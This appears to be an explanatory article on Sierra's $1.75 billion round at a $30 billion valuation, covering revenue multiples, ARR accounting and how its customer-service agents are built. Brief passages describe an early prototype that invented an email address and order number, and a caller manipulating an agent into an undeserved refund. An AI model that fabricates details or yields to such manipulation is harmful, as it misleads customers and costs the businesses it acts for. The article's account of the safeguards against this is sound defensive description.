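# Sierra's $1.75 Billion Funding Round at a $30 Billion Valuation

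## The November 2026 funding round and the company

On 23 November 2026 Sierra, a San Francisco company that builds AI agents for customer service, announced that it was raising $1.75 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. An AI agent is software built on language models that converses with people and takes actions in a company's systems, such as issuing a refund or changing an address. Sierra's agents answer customers' calls and messages for large businesses, including banks, insurers, retailers and telephone companies. The company launched its product in February 2024. In October 2026 it reported annual recurring revenue (ARR), the current rate of recurring revenue expressed as a yearly sum, of more than $400 million. The $30 billion valuation therefore depends mostly on revenue that Sierra has yet to earn, and most of the public figures relevant to it come from Sierra itself.

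### The terms of the round

In a funding round, a private company sells shares to investors for cash. Its valuation is the agreed price per share multiplied by the total number of shares. One or two lead investors usually negotiate the terms, and the others invest on the same terms. In Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026), the founders, Bret Taylor and Clay Bavor, named Greenoaks and Lightspeed Venture Partners as the leads. They said every firm that had led an earlier round was investing again: Benchmark, Sequoia, Greenoaks, GV (Google's venture capital arm) and Tiger Global.

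Greenoaks appears on both lists, so one of the two firms setting the price already had a stake in Sierra. That makes the price better evidence of value in one way and worse in another. Existing shareholders often know a company's accounts better than outsiders do, and two of the returning firms had board seats at launch, Sequoia through Ravi Gupta and Benchmark through Peter Fenton. But a higher price also raises the value these firms can report for the shares they already hold. Lightspeed is the only named investor that had not led a Sierra round before, so its agreement to the price is the closest the announcement comes to an outsider's opinion.

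Taylor and Bavor wrote "We're raising", in the present tense, and gave no date on which the round had closed or would close. Until a round closes, investors have promised money but have not necessarily paid it, so it was not yet known whether Sierra had received the $1.75 billion. Probably only paperwork remained, because companies seldom publish a price and a list of investors before the investors have agreed to both.

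It is also unclear whether the $30 billion is a post-money valuation, which includes the new money, or a pre-money valuation, which doesn't. If it is post-money, Sierra was valued at $28.25 billion before the round, and the new shares make up 1.75/30, or about 5.8%, of the company. If it is pre-money, Sierra is valued at $31.75 billion after the round, and the new shares make up 1.75/31.75, or about 5.5%. The difference is small for a buyer, but it affects comparisons with the previous round, in May 2026, which Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, put at $15.8 billion post-money. Sierra's valuation rose to 1.9 times that figure in six months if the $30 billion is post-money, or 2.0 times if it is pre-money.

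Press reports do not settle whether the round is complete or whether $30 billion is the post-money valuation. Stanciuc (2026) used "raises" in the headline, *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*, but "is raising" in the text. International Business Times' *Salesforce Ex-CEO's AI Startup Sierra Hits $30 Billion Valuation* (2026) states that the two lead firms "led" the round in the subheading and "are leading" it in the article. 杨 (2026) was more definite in *Sierra 完成 17.5 亿美元 F 轮融资，估值达 300 亿美元*, a Chinese report for the technology news site DoNews, writing that Sierra had announced the completion of the round and that $30 billion was the post-money figure. Sierra's post contains neither statement, and 杨 gives no other source. The same article lists almost half of the Fortune 500 as Sierra customers, when Sierra claims almost half of the Fortune 50, so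 its exact wording deserves little weight. The $30 billion figure is still more likely to be post-money, because venture investors usually quote valuations that way and the reported May figure was post-money.

The founders also did not say how much each investor is putting in, how Sierra will spend the money, or whether some of it will go to employees or early investors for their shares instead of to the company. They did not describe the rights that come with the new shares, either. Late investors in private companies often negotiate a right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything, which makes their shares worth more than ordinary ones. Multiplying the price of these protected shares by the company's total number of shares then overstates what the company is worth. The announcement does not include the terms needed to tell whether Sierra's valuation is overstated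 in this way, or by how much.

### The founders and the business they chose

Taylor, the chief executive, co-created Google Maps, served as Facebook's chief technology officer and founded the document-software company Quip. After the business-software company Salesforce bought Quip for $750 million, Taylor became Salesforce's co-chief executive. Taylor also chairs OpenAI's board. Bavor spent 18 years at Google. According to Sierra, Bavor led product and design for Google Workspace, started Google's virtual reality efforts and finally ran Google Labs, its group for experimental products.

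Taylor and Bavor had known each other at Google since 2005. Robison (2024), in *Ex-Salesforce co-CEO Bret Taylor and longtime Googler Clay Bavor raised $110 million*, traces the company to a lunch in Palo Alto in early 2023, just after Taylor left Salesforce. They had no product in mind. Bordeaux writes in *Sierra*, a Contrary Research company profile, that Taylor had seen early previews of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022 and decided to work on language models. The pair then asked business leaders where such models could be useful immediately, according to Bordeaux.

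The founders chose customer service because of its cost. A call to a contact centre costs a company $10 to $20, by Taylor's account, which is often more than the company earns from the customer calling. Many firms therefore cannot afford to talk to their customers much. Taylor argued that language models could cut the cost "by two orders of magnitude", which would bring a $10 call down to about ten cents. Bordeaux reports no calculation behind that figure, and it is best read as the founding idea of the company. If it is even roughly right, companies could save money on the calls they already take and afford conversations they now avoid.

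Sierra came out of secrecy in February 2024 with 30 employees and four named clients: WeightWatchers, the radio company SiriusXM, the speaker maker Sonos and the footwear brand OluKai. The company told Robison that its agents were already handling hundreds of thousands of conversations a month. Unusually for a software startup, Sierra built each agent for the client instead of selling tools for clients to build their own. Bavor compared buying such tools to buying lumber and fabric at a hardware store, and said, "Most people just want to buy a couch." Robison noted then that the business might grow more slowly this way, since every new client means more work for Sierra's own staff. The company has since moved part of the way towards selling tools. In the November 2026 post, the founders wrote that any team at a client can now set an agent's goals and limits and have Ghostwriter, Sierra's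 AI tool for making agents, build and test it.

Bordeaux reports that over half of Sierra's clients have yearly revenue of at least $1 billion, and Sierra said in its February 2026 *Year two in review* that one in four have more than $10 billion. Firms of that size have millions of customers asking similar things, so one well-made agent can take a great many calls. They also tend to buy slowly, because several departments review each purchase and the agent has to be connected to old computer systems. As an example of how quickly it can get through this, Sierra cites a healthcare company that went live seven weeks after the project started, though this is a single case that Sierra chose itself.

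### What happens when a customer calls

Suppose a customer buys sandals online in the wrong size and phones the shop to return them. Without an AI agent, the customer picks an option from a recorded menu, waits, and reads the order number to an employee who is searching through several programs at once. If that employee cannot arrange the return, the customer has to explain the problem again to another department. Bordeaux describes this as the normal course of a customer service problem, usually after the customer has searched the company's help pages without success.

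A Sierra agent answers the call in a synthetic voice and asks what the customer needs. The customer explains in ordinary words, and the agent can follow even if the customer interrupts it or corrects a digit of the order number. It finds the order in the shop's records and checks it against the shop's return rules, such as whether the sandals are still within the return period. Then it offers what the rules allow. If the customer wants a larger size instead of a refund, the agent can enter the exchange itself. If the replacement costs more, it can take a card payment during the call, a feature Sierra added in 2026.

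Some calls go beyond what the shop has authorised the agent to do, such as when a customer says the sandals caused an injury. The agent then collects the details, writes a summary and passes the call to a human employee, who should not have to ask for everything again. This handover is called escalation.

An older chatbot that only answers questions could have recited the return policy, but the customer would still have had to find someone to carry out the return. An agent that acts can process the return itself, but it can also make a mistake by refunding an order that does not qualify or refusing one that does. The shop's interest in Sierra depends on how often the agent completes returns correctly and how rarely it makes these mistakes.

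Sierra's pricing follows from the same distinction. Under outcome-based pricing, the client pays only when the agent achieves a result the two companies agreed on in advance, in this example a completed return. Most AI suppliers charge by usage, so a long, useless conversation costs the client more than a short, successful one.

GV's *Sierra*, the investment firm's statement on the May 2026 round, describes an early product for frequent, everyday requests such as returns, password resets and billing. The outcomes the founders listed in November go well beyond these: originating a loan, onboarding a driver, paying an insurance claim and persuading a subscriber to stay.

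### The founders' case for the price

That longer list reflects Taylor and Bavor's belief that an AI agent will become the "digital front door" of every business, the first thing a customer meets, whether to complain, buy, borrow or cancel. Bordeaux reports that they expect agents to matter more than company websites do today. This idea affects the valuation because a firm that only replaces call-centre work can earn, at most, part of what companies now spend on call centres, while one whose agents handle all these requests could also take a share of the revenue that comes in through them. The founders cite their current revenue as a sign that this shift is under way, but they do not say how much of it comes from service calls and how much from sales, lending or claims.

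The founders also addressed the fear that AI is a bubble, meaning that the enormous sums going into it will not earn an adequate return. They answered that some of the oldest and most heavily regulated companies in the world are deploying AI the fastest, and named 16 clients founded before 1900, from the bank BNY (1784) to Cox Automotive (1898). Business from such firms is some evidence for their case, because these firms are usually cautious, and a bank must satisfy lawyers and regulators before it lets software speak to its account holders. The founders seem to have been surprised by this too. When Sierra reported its first $100 million of ARR in November 2025, they wrote that they had expected internet-era companies to experiment early but had not imagined that long-established ones would join them.

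The list is weaker support for the word "fastest", because it contains no launch dates and no younger companies for comparison. Nine of the 16 companies are in banking, insurance or healthcare, which are heavily regulated, but the others include a vacuum cleaner maker, a clothing retailer and a lawn-care brand, which are old but not especially regulated. Seven of the names link to customer stories on Sierra's website, most of the rest link to social media posts, and HSBC's links to the registration page for a Sierra event in London.

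The worry about a bubble is that investors are paying too much, which could be true even if old companies are adopting quickly. Railways and the internet spread as widely as their promoters had hoped, yet many people who bought the shares at the top lost money. To answer the worry, the founders would have to show what clients gain from the agents and what Sierra keeps after its costs, and the post gives neither figure. They also cited the record stock market listing the week before, which Stanciuc identifies as Anthropic's, as a sign of the value that AI has created. The listing does show what investors will pay, but they would also pay high prices in a bubble.

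### Almost half of the Fortune 50

Sierra's best-known claim about its customers is that they include almost half of the Fortune 50, *Fortune* magazine's yearly list of the 50 American companies with the highest revenue. That would be at most 24 companies, and Stanciuc reports the claim as Sierra's own statement.

A company counts as a customer whether it has given Sierra all its calls or a trial on one phone line. Large corporations commonly use several suppliers at once, and one with dozens of brands or departments may have signed up for only one of them. For example, the insurer Guardian, which is not in the Fortune 50, recently handed Sierra a million calls a year, according to Stanciuc, all of them about dental insurance. That is a large volume of work, but in a single line of business. The claim about Fortune 50 customers includes no such detail, so it shows that Sierra can sign up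 very large companies but not how much they use the agents or pay for them.

Sierra's count of Fortune 50 customers has also changed little. In May 2026, Quartz reported, Taylor put Sierra's share of the Fortune 50 at more than 40%, which is at least 21 companies, so the number can have risen by at most three between May and November. Any large increase in revenue over those months must have come mainly from existing customers using the agents more, from companies outside the Fortune 50, or from a few very large contracts.

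## What the revenue figures and the $30 billion price mean

Investors often compare young software companies by revenue multiple, which is a company's valuation divided by its yearly revenue. Sierra doesn't publish its yearly revenue, so outsiders can only calculate its multiple from ARR. A $30 billion valuation divided by $400 million of ARR gives a multiple of 75. Without further growth, Sierra would take 75 years to earn $30 billion, even if it had no costs. The price is reasonable only if revenue becomes many times larger.

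Part of the $30 billion is cash, so the multiple on the business itself is somewhat lower. Sierra said in May 2026 that it had more than $1 billion to invest, and it is now raising another $1.75 billion. If it has spent little of the first sum and the $30 billion is post-money, about $2.75 billion of the valuation is cash. The remaining $27.25 billion is 68 times ARR.

### The price at each round

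The table pairs each of Sierra's rounds with the ARR figure closest to it in time. "Company" means that Sierra or Taylor gave the figure. The one outside estimate comes from Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies. Sacra also lists the amounts and valuations of the earlier rounds.

| Round | Sum raised | Valuation | Closest ARR figure | Source of ARR | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
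| Early 2024 | $110 million | nearly $1 billion | none published | – | – |
| October 2024 | $175 million | $4.5 billion | about $20 million (November 2024) | Company | 225 |
| | | | $26 million (end of 2024) | Outside estimate | 173 |
| September 2025 | $350 million | $10 billion | $100 million (November 2025) | Company | 100 |
| May 2026 | $950 million | $15.8 billion | $200 million (about May 2026) | Company | 79 |
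| November 2026 | $1.75 billion | $30 billion | over $400 million (October 2026) | Company | 75 or slightly less |

The multiple has fallen at every round with an available figure. Between September 2025 and November 2026, the valuation tripled while reported ARR quadrupled, so the newest investors are paying less for each dollar of ARR than earlier investors did. The fall has slowed, though. From May to November, the valuation and ARR both roughly doubled, so the multiple barely changed.

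These multiples are approximate because the ARR figures and the valuations rarely date from the same day. Sierra gave no ARR when it announced the September 2025 round, so the widely repeated multiple of 100 uses the $100 million it reported two months later. If ARR had grown at a steady rate over the year before that report, it would have been about $76 million in September, and the multiple would have been about 130. Asplund's *Sierra vs Decagon*, also published by Sacra, dates the $100 million to October 2025 and also arrives at 100.

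A later revenue figure can make an old price look cheap. Sacra divides the May 2026 valuation by the October ARR to get a multiple of 39.5, though it notes that the revenue came after the round. When the May round was announced, Quartz still put ARR at $150 million, which would make the multiple 105.

Sierra is effectively the only source for its revenue, because Sacra's estimates offer little independent confirmation. Sacra's figures of $100 million, $150 million, $200 million and $400 million match the amounts Sierra announced, so they probably come from those announcements. Sacra adds only two year-end estimates, $26 million for 2024 and $130 million for 2025.

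### From $100 million to $400 million in a year

Sierra counts its progress in quarters from its launch in February 2024. It reported $100 million of ARR after seven quarters, around the end of October 2025. It then had what it called its first $50 million quarter and began its third year with more than $150 million. When it announced that it was hiring Julia Brau Donnelly, Sierra said it had reached $200 million in nine quarters, which would be around the end of April 2026. It therefore added roughly $50 million of ARR in each of the eighth and ninth quarters.

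ARR then passed $400 million in October. According to 杨, it grew by more than $150 million in the third quarter. That article has errors elsewhere, but this figure is consistent with Sierra's totals. Sierra's financial year seems to begin in February, so its third quarter probably runs from August to October. If ARR rose by $150 million that quarter to a little over $400 million, it was about $250 million at the end of July. That means ARR grew by about $50 million from May to July, as it had in each of the previous two quarters, and by about three times as much from August to October.

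The quarterly amounts look more like a sudden jump, although Sacra's description of the same period, a doubling in five months after an earlier doubling in six, makes the growth sound smooth and only slightly faster. A few very large contracts could have caused the jump, as could Horizon, a product Sierra launched in July 2026 whose agents call and text people over weeks or months to sell insurance or refinance loans. Sierra has not said how much either contributed.

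If Sierra keeps adding $150 million of ARR a quarter, its ARR will reach $1 billion in October 2027, and the $30 billion price will be 30 times ARR. If the jump was a one-off and Sierra goes back to adding $50 million a quarter, ARR will be $600 million by then, and the same price will be 50 times ARR.

杨 also writes that the revenue Sierra added in the third quarter exceeded its revenue for the whole previous year, but 杨 appears to be confusing ARR with revenue. An extra $150 million of ARR brings in only about $37.5 million more each quarter. Sacra estimates that Sierra's ARR rose from $26 million to $130 million in 2025. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, revenue that year was probably around $65 million. The statement is true of ARR, since Sierra added $104 million in 2025 by the same estimates.

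Sierra looks more expensive by past revenue than by ARR, because a fast-growing company has earned much less over the past year than its current annual rate. If Sierra's ARR was $100 million, $150 million, $200 million, $250 million and $400 million at the ends of successive quarters, it would have earned about $210 million between November 2025 and October 2026. The $30 billion price is about 140 times that. This rough estimate assumes that ARR turns into revenue immediately, which depends on how Sierra counts ARR.

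### Why ARR is hard to define for Sierra

A client with an ordinary software subscription at a fixed $1 million a year adds $1 million to ARR for as long as it stays. Sierra's clients pay according to what the agents achieve, though Sacra reports that some pay by the number of conversations instead, particularly for routine requests. Either way, a client's bill can change from month to month, so there are several defensible ways to convert it to a yearly rate.

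To keep the sums easy, suppose a shop pays $1 for each return that an agent completes. The contract commits the shop to paying at least $600,000 a year. The agent completes 200,000 returns each in December and January, when people send back presents, and 80,000 in each of the other ten months. This contract can give four different revenue figures.

| Way of counting | ARR from the shop |
|---|---|
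| Minimum that the contract guarantees | $600,000 |
| October bill multiplied by 12 | $960,000 |
| Total of the past 12 months' bills | $1.2 million |
| December bill multiplied by 12 | $2.4 million |

The highest figure is four times the lowest. The guaranteed minimum is the safest figure, but it leaves out half of what the shop pays. Multiplying the December bill by 12 assumes that every month's bill will be as high as December's.

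Pilots can also inflate ARR. A client may pay $50,000 to try an agent on one phone line for three months, and counting that as $200,000 of ARR treats a trial as a lasting contract. Some software companies also include in ARR contracts they have signed but not yet put into service. At Sierra, the delay before launch can be short. The company says Nordstrom's voice agent took five weeks to launch, Cigna's eight and Singtel's ten. But Sierra chose these examples, and a large bank could well take longer.

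Seasonal peaks probably don't explain Sierra's growth. Sierra claims to work with many large retailers, and its first $50 million quarter included the Christmas season. But ARR kept rising in the spring, when a figure inflated by holiday calls would have fallen. The $400 million figure also dates from October, before the busiest shopping weeks.

### What Sierra has said about its method

Taylor explained the method in some detail in November 2025, in an interview for *Sierra's revenue flex*, an article in the technology newsletter Sources. Sierra signs contracts for at least 12 months, and often for several years. It bills each year in advance and gives clients 30 days to pay after signing. Taylor contrasted this with AI startups that multiply a good month's revenue by 12, which gives a figure that can disappear as quickly as their users do. The article compares Sierra's approach with that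 of listed business-software companies such as Salesforce and ServiceNow.

If Sierra counts only contracted payments, its ARR is more dependable than most startups' figures. A client that has paid for a year in advance cannot get its money back by leaving next month. It is unclear, however, how advance billing fits with charging only for results. Presumably a client commits to a certain number of outcomes, pays for them at the start of the year and settles any difference later. Taylor did not explain what happens if the agent achieves fewer outcomes than the client has paid for. If Sierra refunds the difference, part of its ARR depends on the agents' performance. If Sierra keeps the money, its income is safer, but the client is no longer paying only for results.

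It is also unclear from the interview whether Sierra counts use above the committed amount as recurring. In the shop example, the guaranteed minimum is $600,000 and the shop spends $1.2 million, so Sierra may count the extra $600,000 or leave it out. Taylor was also describing the company when it had a quarter of its present ARR. The November 2026 announcement does not include Sierra's method for calculating the $400 million.

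Taylor openly said that Sierra published the number to show potential employees and clients that it was ahead of its competitors. Sources describes ARR as a recruiting pitch for AI startups generally. The figure may still be accurate, but Sierra chose when to publish it and how to define it.

Auditors normally check revenue rather than ARR, because accounting rules define revenue but let each company define ARR. To verify the $400 million, an auditor would need the signed contracts, with guaranteed payments separated from estimates of future use, and invoices and bank records to confirm that clients had paid. The auditor would also need each agent's start date, a list of pilots, and a record of all refunds, credits and cancellations. A simpler check would be to wait for the next quarter's accounts, which should show about $100 million of revenue if $400 million is the true current rate. Taylor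 told CNBC in May that a stock market listing was "definitely in our future", according to Quartz, and a listing would require Sierra to publish audited accounts.

An audit of today's contracts could not show how many clients will renew them. Sierra had about $100 million of ARR at the end of October 2025, so at least $300 million of its current ARR is less than a year old. Because the contracts last 12 months or more, most of that revenue has probably not come up for renewal yet. Taylor told Sources that building a durable revenue stream from large and regulated companies was "incredibly challenging", and offered Sierra's contracts as evidence that it had done so. The contracts show that clients were willing to commit for a year, but to judge whether the revenue will last, a buyer would need the renewal rate among clients who signed in 2024 and early 2025, which Sierra has not published.

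### How much Sierra would have to grow

No company stays at 75 times revenue forever. As growth slows, investors pay less for each dollar of revenue because they expect less future growth. The revenue Sierra needs to justify its $30 billion price therefore depends on the multiple investors will pay once the company has matured.

At a multiple of 10 times ARR, Sierra would need $3 billion of ARR to be worth $30 billion. That is 7.5 times its current ARR, or about 2.9 doublings. Sierra would reach it in under 15 months if ARR kept doubling at its latest pace, or in the autumn of 2029 if ARR doubled once a year.

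That growth would only keep the valuation at $30 billion. For the new investors to triple their money in five years, a return of about 25% a year, Sierra would have to be worth $90 billion. At 10 times revenue, that would require $9 billion of ARR, so ARR would have to grow by about 86% a year.

ARR does not have to grow by the same percentage every year. It could triple in the first year, double in the second, and then grow by 70%, 50% and 47%. Growth would be slower every year than the fourfold increase Sierra has just reported, and ARR would still reach $9 billion. But if ARR doubled in the first year and then grew by 70%, 50%, 40% and 30%, it would reach only $3.7 billion, even though it would have grown more than ninefold. At 10 times revenue, Sierra would then be worth $37 billion, and the investors would have earned about 4% a year.

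Both examples leave out dilution. When Sierra sells new shares to raise money or gives them to employees, each existing share represents a smaller part of the company. Sierra sold about 6% of itself in each of its last two rounds, which were six months apart. If it issued new shares equal to 6% of the company every year for five years, today's investors would keep about 73% of their original percentage. To triple their money, Sierra would then have to be worth about $123 billion, with ARR of $12.3 billion. ARR would have to grow about 98% a year to reach that level. With the same dilution, investors would lose about 9% of their money on the slower path above.

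The multiple of 10 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. The next table shows the same calculation, before dilution, for a range of multiples at the end of five years.

| Multiple after five years | ARR needed to be worth $30 billion | Yearly growth | ARR needed to be worth $90 billion | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $6 billion | 72% | $18 billion | 114% |
| 7 | $4.3 billion | 61% | $12.9 billion | 100% |
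| 10 | $3 billion | 50% | $9 billion | 86% |
| 15 | $2 billion | 38% | $6 billion | 72% |
| 20 | $1.5 billion | 30% | $4.5 billion | 62% |

A multiple of 10 may be generous. Samsara, a listed company that sells software to vehicle fleet operators, reported $2.3 billion of ARR in December 2026. Its stock market value was $15.9 billion, based on figures in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Samsara hits $2.3B ARR with record million-dollar customer additions* (2026). That is about 7 times ARR for a company already close to the size Sierra would have to reach. Samsara is only one company, but Salesforce also paid only about nine times ARR for Sierra's competitor Fin. At Samsara's multiple, Sierra would have to double its ARR every year for five years to triple the new investors' money, even before dilution.

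A company that is still growing quickly after five years could be worth more than 10 times its revenue. The multiple also depends on its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of delivering the service. In an interview with The Information, Taylor said he was happy to be earning software margins instead of those of computing infrastructure suppliers. Sierra has not published its margin. If it kept 60 cents of each dollar of revenue, compared with 80 cents at a typical software company, a buyer paying the same price per dollar of gross profit would pay 7.5 times Sierra's revenue instead of 10.

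Taylor puts worldwide spending on customer service at about $400 billion a year, as Quartz reported, and $9 billion is a little over 2% of that. But this is what companies spend now, mostly without AI, and Sierra promises to do the work for much less. If AI agents did the work for a tenth of the present price, the market would shrink to $40 billion unless companies started taking many more calls. Sierra would then need more than a fifth of the market to reach $9 billion from customer service alone.

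### The arguments over the multiple

Even before the 2026 rounds, TechCrunch's *Bret Taylor's Sierra reaches $100M ARR in under two years* called 100 times revenue "a hefty valuation", despite the company's exceptionally fast growth. Sierra has since justified part of that price. The $10 billion valuation that investors agreed to in September 2025 is only 25 times Sierra's ARR in October 2026, and the $4.5 billion valuation from October 2024 is about 11 times. Someone who refused to invest in 2024 because 200 times revenue seemed absurd would have missed a more than sixfold rise in Sierra's valuation.

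Peter Fenton of Benchmark also emphasized speed in May 2026, telling CNBC of Sierra's revenue, "It's ridiculous how quickly that happened," according to Quartz. The growth is remarkable if the figures are right, but it is easier to quadruple $100 million than $400 million. The earlier investors' gains are also still mostly on paper, because they come from the higher price that later investors, some of them the same firms, agreed to pay.

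GV, which co-led the May round, gave a different reason to expect more growth. It said clients had moved "far beyond customer service" and were using Sierra's agents in work that brings in revenue. This would resolve the worry about a shrinking market if such work made up a large part of Sierra's revenue, but Sierra has not disclosed the share.

Another doubt applies to all software companies. PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private investment, described a common view among investors that language models will turn business software into a commodity, reduce its profit margins and end the recurring revenue model. Share prices of listed software companies had collapsed by then. PitchBook called the view "a false narrative", but its argument is about software in general, so it supports Sierra's price only indirectly. Even if recurring revenue survives, a buyer can pay too much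 for it, and the fall in listed companies' prices also lowers the multiple Sierra can expect when it matures.

In the Sources interview, Taylor called the dot-com boom of the late 1990s the closest comparison to the present wave of AI. He said everyone knew then that online shopping would be big, but working at Amazon turned out very differently from working at Buy.com. He also expects the many specialist AI companies to merge into a few large ones, and wants Sierra to be one of the buyers.

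That is a good argument for taking a job at the leader, but less reassuring for someone buying shares at 75 times ARR. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after their peak in December 1999 and took about ten years to recover, even though the company grew for most of that time.

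## How the agents are built and run

Sierra can grow as fast as its valuation requires only if large companies keep buying its agents instead of building their own. They could build their own because most of the agents' intelligence comes from language models that anyone can buy. *Why the best agents are simpler than you think* (Donner, 2026), a summary of an interview with Sierra's head of product, Zack Reneau-Wedeen, lists Claude, Gemini and GPT-class models among those Sierra runs. Sierra's own contribution is the software around the models, which gives them a client's rules, connects them to the client's records, checks what they do and makes them fast enough for a phone call.

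An early prototype showed why models need such software. Bavor described it in a 2024 Sequoia Capital interview, *Sierra Co-Founder Clay Bavor on Making Customer-Facing AI Agents Delightful*. Sierra had given a model a five-step procedure for returns. When a customer asked to return an order, the model skipped to the fifth step and tried to return shoes using a made-up email address ("johndoe@example.com") and order number. Models have since become much better at following procedures, so the problem that some of Sierra's software addresses is now smaller.

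### From a company's rules to a working agent

A client begins by writing down what the agent is for and what it must not do. Sierra's *What is voice AI?*, a guide for corporate buyers, advises them to define the outcome, the information the agent must collect, the actions it may take and the cases it must pass to a person. It also advises them to choose an event in their own systems that proves the job is done. For the shop that sells sandals, this would be a return entered in the order records, because the agent could be wrong when it tells the customer that the return is booked.

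Sierra gives its agents more freedom under some rules than others. *From LLMs to enterprise-grade agents* is strictest about fraud, illegal activity and attempts to manipulate the agent, and accepts robotic answers in those cases. The agent must also follow brand guidelines and sensitive policies closely, but with more tact. In ordinary procedures, it should follow the spirit of the rule. For example, it needs an order number to process a return, but demanding one pedantically from a frustrated customer may be the wrong approach. The agent has the most freedom in its tone.

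The client then connects the agent to its own systems. On its page for *Agent Studio*, the product clients use to build and manage agents, Sierra advertises more than 40 ready-made connections to outside knowledge bases, record systems and contact centres, and tools for building others. Ordinary software, not a language model, controls what the agent can open. According to ZenML's *Building Production AI Agents with Advanced Testing, Voice Architecture, and Multi-Model Orchestration* (2025), an agent gets only the information that the identified customer could see on the client's website. A caller who tricks the model into requesting a stranger's order should therefore get nothing, but might still get it to issue an undeserved refund on their own order unless the client's software also checks the refund rules.

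Sierra's platform has four layers, from the one closest to the client's staff down to the one closest to the models.

| Layer | What it does | Who writes or runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Ghostwriter | Turns requests and documents into procedures | An AI agent that client staff direct |
| Journeys | Hold the procedures in plain language | Client staff, Sierra staff or Ghostwriter |
| Agent SDK | Sets out the steps and tools in code | Engineers, or automatic translation from Journeys |
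| Agent OS | Divides the work into tasks and sends each to a suitable model | Sierra |

A Journey for returns might have the agent ask for an order number, read the return policy, query the order system and offer a refund or an exchange. Software then translates the Journey into Agent SDK code. ZenML, which publishes summaries of how companies use language models, covers the same interview as Donner at greater length and describes this translation as deterministic, meaning that the same Journey always produces the same code. The language models still have some freedom during a call in interpreting what the customer wants and choosing their words. Sierra's public test τ-bench appears as "TAL-bench" in ZenML's summary, so the summary probably comes from an automatic transcript and its smaller details may be unreliable.

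Sierra introduced Ghostwriter in early 2026. *Agents as a Service*, the launch post, says clients can give Ghostwriter written procedures, call transcripts, audio recordings and photographs of whiteboard sketches. It picks out the usual cases and the exceptions and builds an agent from them. Ghostwriter writes Journeys instead of code so that people who know the return policy but can't program can read the result. Language models had not seen the Journeys format in training, so Sierra has to explain it in their instructions. ZenML reports that this was easier than expected.

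This has moved work from Sierra to its clients. In 2024, Bavor told Sequoia Capital that most people developing agents worked at Sierra. By 2025, according to ZenML, teams built most agents without code, and clients built many of them without Sierra's staff. Robison's early worry about the workload of Sierra's staff is therefore less serious now, but it still applies because Sierra employs "agent builders" who work closely with individual large clients.

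Before a release, the client's team reviews the changes and runs the agent through simulated conversations. Failed simulations can block the release, as failed tests do in ordinary software development. Sierra promises in *Ghostwriter* that staff can see everything the tool has built before it goes live.

After release, automatic monitors check every conversation and flag a few for people to review. Another tool, Explorer, answers questions such as why the agent resolved fewer problems last week. When employees settle a case that the agent had to hand over, Sierra's software can draft a help article from what they did. Ghostwriter can then suggest a fix. Sierra is working towards agents that make some corrections by themselves, but ZenML reports that most of Sierra's largest clients want to review every change.

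### One turn of a phone call

Suppose the sandals customer has already proved who they are and asks to swap the pair, which is too small, for a size nine. Their phone number alone would not have been proof, because families and offices share phones. Sierra lets clients verify customers with a confirmation code on the phone or a link in a chat.

The agent now has a second or two to reply. If the silence lasts longer, callers start to wonder whether the line has dropped, according to ZenML. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) states that voice applications typically need to respond in under one second. The phone network uses part of this time. *Building voice AI that can keep up with real conversations*, by engineers at Webex, Cisco's communications business, puts the return path over an ordinary phone line at about half a second and their agent's total delay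 at about 1.3 seconds.

The table shows how an agent could save time on this turn. The times are invented for illustration, though 0.7 seconds for working out a reply is realistic. *Engineering for Real-Time Voice Agent Latency*, by engineers at Sierra's competitor Cresta, gives a range of 250 milliseconds to over a second for a model to start answering.

| Step | Example time | When it can run |
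|---|---|---|
| Detect the end of the speech and complete the transcript | 0.3 s | When the customer stops talking |
| Screen the words for abuse | 0.2 s | While the agent works out its reply |
| Fetch the customer's order | 0.4 s | At the start of the call |
| Find the shop's exchange rules | 0.3 s | While the customer is still talking |
| Choose an action and write a reply | 0.7 s | Once the transcript is complete |
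| Check the reply | 0.2 s | After the reply |
| Begin speaking | 0.2 s | After the check |

These steps take 2.3 seconds when run one after another. If the agent fetches the order and rules early and screens the words while it works out the reply, the customer waits 1.4 seconds. The phone line adds half a second, bringing the totals to 2.8 and 1.9 seconds, so only the second arrangement meets a two-second limit.

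The agent works ahead by guessing what it will need. For example, it may search for the exchange rules while a more capable model is still determining whether they are needed, then discard the result if they aren't. ZenML reports that about a third of the model calls in a typical turn are preparatory guesses of this kind. The agent can look up information this way because an unnecessary search is harmless, but it has to settle on an action before changing the shop's records because an unnecessary refund would do harm.

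Detecting the end of a sentence is difficult, and an agent that gets it wrong either interrupts the customer or adds silence. Sierra's *Engineering low-latency voice agents* says that the company trained its own model for this and cut the delay by hundreds of milliseconds. However, Cresta notes that an agent should wait longer when someone is spelling out a name. The agent also listens while it speaks and has to distinguish a customer saying "mm-hm" from one saying "no, wait".

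If the agent finds a pair in size nine and the customer accepts the exchange, the agent sends the request to the shop's order system and waits for the result. This can take several seconds, so the agent may say that it is looking up the order. Speech software prepares greetings and other common phrases in advance, and starts playing a longer reply before it has produced all the audio.

Sierra measures its delay from the end of the customer's speech to the first relevant response. It criticises other systems for shortening this time with filler such as "let me check". But its own agents say "Let me pull up your order details" during long waits, and Sierra does not explain in its post whether that counts as a relevant response. It also gives no typical delay for its agents that a buyer could compare with Webex's 1.3 seconds. My AskAI's *Sierra AI* lists voice delay among Sierra's limitations,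 but My AskAI sells a competing product. A buyer would do better to time real calls, especially calls where the agent has to change a record.

### Why Sierra uses more than 15 models

Sierra says in *Constellation of models* that it builds its agents from more than 15 models. Some are frontier models, the most capable available, from big AI companies. Others are open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, or Sierra's own. A single turn may involve 10 to 15 of them, according to ZenML, but frontier models usually do most of the reasoning in one or two calls.

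Sierra says it divides the work among different models because the tasks have different requirements. Looking up an order has to be quick and requires little thought, so a small model is enough. Spotting a suspicious caller requires very consistent judgment. Applying a complicated insurance policy means reading a long document without missing or inventing a detail. Choosing the right words for an upset customer requires a good sense of tone. Sierra argues that no single model does all of this well, because models that reason well often get much worse when they have to answer quickly, and models that sound natural can handle long documents poorly.

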